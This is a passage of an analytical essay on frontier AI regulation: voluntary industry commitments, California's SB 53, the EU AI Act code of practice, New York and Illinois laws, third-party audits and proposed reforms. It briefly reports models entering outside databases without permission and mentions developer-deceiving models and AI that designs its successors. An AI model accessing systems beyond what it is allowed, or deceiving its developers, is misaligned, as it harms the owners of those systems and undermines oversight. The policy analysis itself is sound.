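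Some companies now want to go further than voluntary promises. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and wants governments to build on the standards and practices emerging across industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the White House accord a start, and Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but sees it as a path towards self-regulation.

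Others think such promises reduce the pressure on lawmakers. The White House accord came at a convenient time, five weeks before the midterm elections. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said of the accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which implies the government has less to do. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

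The history of the 2023 commitments gives this view some support. Companies were to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. More than three years later, the federal government has obtained a second set of voluntary promises and still has no general law on frontier models. But this doesn't prove that the promises caused the delay. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress can't agree on any, so there might be no law even if companies had promised nothing.

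Voluntary promises seem to help most where a legislature already wants to act, because lawmakers can copy them. A government that prefers not to regulate can cite them as an alternative to regulation. The same company can benefit both ways, by citing its voluntary work as a reason to delay a law and later asking for a law that matches what it already does.

Turning a promise into law also preserves its faults. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework achieves little if the framework says that the company "may consider" stopping. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting with the best commitments companies have made instead of the typical ones. A company would find it hard to call a requirement impossible if a rival had already committed to it in writing, although someone would still have to check that the rival was meeting it.

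## What changes when the law refers to a standard

Lawmakers seldom write detailed technical instructions. They usually refer to a document that somebody else wrote, and a text that companies were free to ignore then starts to affect what they must do. The size of the effect depends on the law's wording. A law could require developers to follow a particular standard, or to explain how they use standards in general. A developer that ignored the standard would break the first law but might satisfy the second.

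### How a voluntary text gains legal force

The most direct way for a law to use a standard is to make it compulsory. Most American states, for example, enforce an electrical code written by the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. Roberts and Ziosi explain in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that this lets regulators use standards bodies' expertise without writing complex specifications again. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions.

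A law can create a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators presume a company has met the legal requirement if it follows the standard. A company may use another method, but it has to persuade the regulator that this method also meets the requirement. Most companies would rather follow the standard, so it can become almost compulsory even though the law doesn't require it.

Customers can also write a standard into a contract. The US government is a large customer, and a 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, directs federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical, in both purchasing and regulation. If INCITS approves its framework for frontier AI, agencies could start asking suppliers to follow it. Private buyers will probably have less influence. In some industries a few dominant buyers can make all their suppliers get certified, but Roberts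 and Ziosi point out that buyers' power is more diffuse for general-purpose models because so many sectors use them.

Finally, a standard can be evidence in court. If a model harms someone and the victim sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Either side can point to whether the developer followed industry guidance, but that doesn't settle the case. In the 1932 case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tug companies supplied radios either, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that did only what its competitors did could lose for the same reason.

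### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require frontier safety frameworks. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

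The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define these terms, name any document or require a company to adopt one. A company could apparently comply by listing the documents it uses and explaining why it rejects the others.

Even so, the clause gives these texts more weight. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is an obvious candidate for "industry-consensus best practices", since the Forum presents one of its biology briefs as emerging industry consensus. ISO/IEC 42119 is an international standard series, and the INCITS framework would be a national standard. Companies helped write all of them. The clause is general enough to cover future documents too, so an industry group can add to the texts it covers without a vote in the legislature.

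A sentence of guidance can become enforceable in four steps:

1. An industry group publishes advice on how to test for a dangerous capability.
2. A developer writes in its framework that it will follow the advice.
3. The law requires the developer to comply with its own framework.
4. If the developer doesn't, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about complying with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But the Forum's guidance on capability assessments is vague. It doesn't require any particular method, so the attorney general would find it hard to prove that a developer had broken a promise to follow it.

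Another part of the law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Matching industry best practice in these reports is "encouraged, but not required", so a developer could leave out example questions and details of elicitation, which are on the STREAM checklist, and still comply.

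Legislators didn't always follow the industry's approach. The measure of added danger that the Forum proposed to NIST could have included rival AI models in the baseline. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so a developer can't dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

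### The first year

According to Lawfare, SB 53 formalised what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all of them reported enough. SB 53 is therefore mainly a test of whether a legal duty makes company frameworks more reliable.

In a study of the law that the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, Ziosi and twelve co-authors concluded that dangers that had been hypothetical when the law passed were now documented, such as models finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. They called the law a critical first step but said California still needed stronger evaluators, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development. The study is mainly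 a guide for officials, and some of the choices it discusses are basic, such as how detailed a framework should be.

The study calls California's approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that public bodies can check. Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection still looks right, because the law requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

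The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in by a model to another company's network may not count unless the model causes catastrophic harm, injures someone or deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers might therefore not have had to report some of the incidents that most alarmed people this year.

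Better evidence should be available after 1 January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. By that date, the state's technology department must also recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, taking international standards into account.

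The experts involved are a small group, and some who worked on or advised the Carnegie study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. The office will benefit from having someone who has studied the law closely, but some former colleagues now work at the companies and others at the agency that receives the companies' incident reports.

### The European presumption

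Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. If the standard covers data quality but not cybersecurity, the company still has to prove that its system is secure. A standard becomes harmonised when the Commission requests it from CEN and CENELEC, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

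Publication also changes the text's legal status. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in access to them outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. Outsiders therefore have a much better claim to see a finished harmonised standard than the committee's drafts.

The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed it, they adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to get the main texts out by the end of 2026. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses because companies needed the standards to comply. The rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses, and by August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. A delay in a private committee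 can therefore hold up a public law, which gives companies that dislike the law a reason to work slowly in committee, though there is no proof that any have done so for that reason.

As a safeguard against this, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver or deliver something inadequate. These specifications carry the same presumption. Officials would need enough expertise to write them, but even the possibility gives the Commission some leverage over a stalling committee.

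### The code of practice

The 2023 request covered standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has relied on a code of practice instead. Developers may use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Signing it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. However, the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate.

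Independent experts led the drafting of the code. Companies commented on successive drafts and attended separate workshops for model providers. The law set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July. By August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

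In the safety and security chapter, signatories promise rigorous evaluations with internal validity (the result is correct for the conditions of the test), external validity and reproducibility. NIST and the Network include similar requirements in voluntary guidance, but under the chapter a regulator can ask for evidence that a company met them. Signatories must also try to draw out a model's full abilities and normally use independent external evaluators. They may skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

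The code calls for evaluations that are at least "state of the art" but sets no minimum number of questions or maximum margin of error, so someone has to decide what the term means at any given time. It defines best practice as what the providers of the most capable models accept, and the state of the art as something beyond that. Companies therefore can't meet the requirement just by agreeing among themselves that their current tests are sufficient. But regulators will need good evidence from outside the industry to argue that a better method exists.

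The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, and models released before the duties started have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### New York and Illinois

American states have mostly copied California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, repeat California's clause on standards almost word for word.

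| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the company must do about standards | Describe its approach | Describe "in detail" how it handles them | Describe its approach |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
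| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law and can make rules to implement it. It could, for instance, interpret the law's words "in detail" to mean that a developer has to name each standard it uses, the edition and any parts it leaves out. A sentence such as "we take account of relevant standards" would then no longer be enough.

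All three laws also have a limited version of Europe's presumption. State officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's rules on reporting incidents. A developer can then satisfy those rules by following the federal text, but if it chooses this option and fails to meet the text, it breaks state law. A voluntary NIST document could therefore become binding on companies that opt in. In Illinois, following the federal text can satisfy the whole state law, but only if the text also requires similarly strict independent audits.

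The laws offer victims less. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the New York and Illinois laws expressly give private individuals no right to sue over violations. California's law also leaves civil penalties to the attorney general but doesn't expressly deny that right. In all three states, the new duties add to a company's existing ones, so a developer can't defeat a negligence claim simply by showing that it complied with the new law. A victim could also use the developer's framework as evidence of precautions it knew about and considered reasonable.

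### An audit against a company's own framework

The audits are the largest change in Illinois. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. The law firm Cooley (2026) calls the audits a significant move away from self-reported compliance and compares them with those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

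The terms are much more specific than those of the White House accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Auditors need expertise in frontier model safety and get access to unredacted documents. In their report, they must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain their methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

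The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could help write a framework for a fee and audit it the next year. A company may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their notes, which protects secrets but could slow the audit. The law expressly entitles state officials only to a redacted report, although another clause implies that they may hold an unredacted one.

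The auditor's most important limitation is the yardstick. Auditors can report that a framework omits one of the ten required topics, but the law doesn't tell them how good the framework has to be. Suppose one developer promises two days of outside attacks on its safeguards for every new model and another promises 30:

| Developer | Promised | Carried out | Result against its own framework | Result against a standard of 20 days |
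|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | 2 days | Complies | Fails |
| B | 30 days | 27 days | Departs from it | Passes |

A reader of the two audit reports might conclude that A was the safer company. An outside standard would reverse the results and make them comparable, but they might still not be meaningful, because 20 days of poor testing may find less than five days of good testing. If companies had persuaded the committee to require only one day of testing, both developers would pass easily.

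An audit against a company's own framework can still reveal that the company ignores it. For example, xAI promised to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Someone reading only the framework would have missed this, but an auditor would probably have found it quickly. A law needs both this kind of audit and audits against an outside standard if it aims to ensure that companies keep their promises and that those promises are adequate.

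Illinois refers to outside standards only for auditors, whose audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long-established rules of this kind, but there is no equally settled method for auditing a frontier developer. Whoever writes one will have considerable influence over what the Illinois audits examine, so developers and audit firms both have an interest in writing it.

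### Reasons to comply and reasons to weaken the text

Voluntary safety standards need some outside pressure to be widely adopted. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study, and were told that few organisations had adopted the international standards, except for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A legal duty adds that pressure for the companies it covers. Several companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework never did, but the law now requires large frontier developers in California to publish one.

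The strength of the incentive depends partly on the penalty. The next table compares California's maximum penalty for a single violation with the maximum EU fine, using the same revenue figures in dollars and euros.

| Annual revenue | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 million (0.2%) | 15 million (3%) |
| 20 billion | 1 million (0.005%) | 600 million (3%) |

California could sue over several violations, and a court case would also damage a company's reputation. But a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the penalty alone would hardly justify delaying a profitable model.

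Legal force also gives companies a stronger reason to keep requirements out of the text. The best American evidence is California's attempt to make audits compulsory. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, safety tests and the ability to shut a model down, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 passed the next year without compulsory audits, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

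The weaker text then spread to New York. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise replaced much of the bill but kept several of its provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed in March, as closely tracking California's law. Both states dropped the audit requirement that advocates wanted, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Companies that win a concession in the first law may therefore get it in the next one with less effort.

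Lobbying is only one possible explanation. Newsom said SB 1047 would have applied strict standards to large models without adequately considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. That is a reasonable objection whether or not companies also made it. Illinois passed a law requiring audits less than a year after California left them out, so the industry's resistance did not prevent audit requirements everywhere.

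SB 53 also gives developers a less visible way to weaken their obligations, because each developer writes the framework that binds it. Suppose a company makes 20 separate promises and has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one every year. If the failures are independent, it has a 64% chance of breaking at least one that year (1 − 0.95²⁰). With only five promises, the chance falls to 23%. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend fewer promises and more phrases such as "where appropriate", even if the company did not intend to test less.

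A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. If it materially changes its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would make a change like xAI's removal of its limits easier to notice, but the law gives officials no power to reject a poor justification. The company then has to follow the new version instead of the old one.

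Legal force also gives public officials a reason to read a standard closely, as the Commission did before it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. This third effect partly offsets the second. But no official has to approve the Frontier Model Forum's guidance before a California developer cites it.

### Proposed remedies

California's government wants to stop relying on standards that AI companies set for themselves. On 18 November 2026 it released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists wider incident reporting, the power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. An outside baseline would fix the problem of developer A,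 which keeps its promise but promises too little.

These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass most of them. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they get a two-thirds vote, and expects opposition from the federal Justice Department, whose task force targets state AI laws. The state would also need to write the standards. If it has too few experts, it may borrow from the Frontier Model Forum or INCITS, and its standards would again draw on companies' drafts.

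ARI proposed that a government agency lead the work of setting standards. Roberts and Ziosi instead want formal bodies such as ISO to handle well-established problems, while newer and faster organisations write detailed specifications for the latest models. Formal partnerships between the two groups would make it harder for companies to choose whichever forum is most convenient. This seems a sensible answer to the speed problem, but some of the faster organisations belong to the industry, so a law that relied on their specifications would need a public body to approve each one before it took effect.

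California has also begun to regulate the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported on two laws signed in September. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent organisations that can assess AI models, and the state must publish its criteria by May 2027. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) adds that from 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. Illinois's audits begin a year earlier, so the first of them can't rely on California's register.

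Neither California law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 gives them an incentive to do so, since an audit would be, in Moses's words, "relevant to, but not conclusive of" their liability in court. This is close to the rule in the tugboat case and probably the right balance. Developers would look for the most lenient auditor if a favourable audit protected them completely, and few would pay for an audit if it had no effect on liability.

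The industry split over the two laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California would add another set of rules. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The two laws would burden OpenAI fairly little, since neither would force it to undergo an audit, but a national requirement could burden it a good deal more.

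None of the American remedies has a record yet, so there is no direct evidence on which would work best. While they wait for a suitable standard, states could make a smaller change by requiring each developer to name the strictest published standard or best practice on every topic in its framework, list where its own practice falls short and explain why. British listed companies already report on their corporate governance in a similar way, known as "comply or explain". Developers would remain free to reject a bad standard, and auditors could check whether the list was complete. Once any rival had published a promise to test for 30 days, developer A would have to list its own two days of testing as a shortfall.
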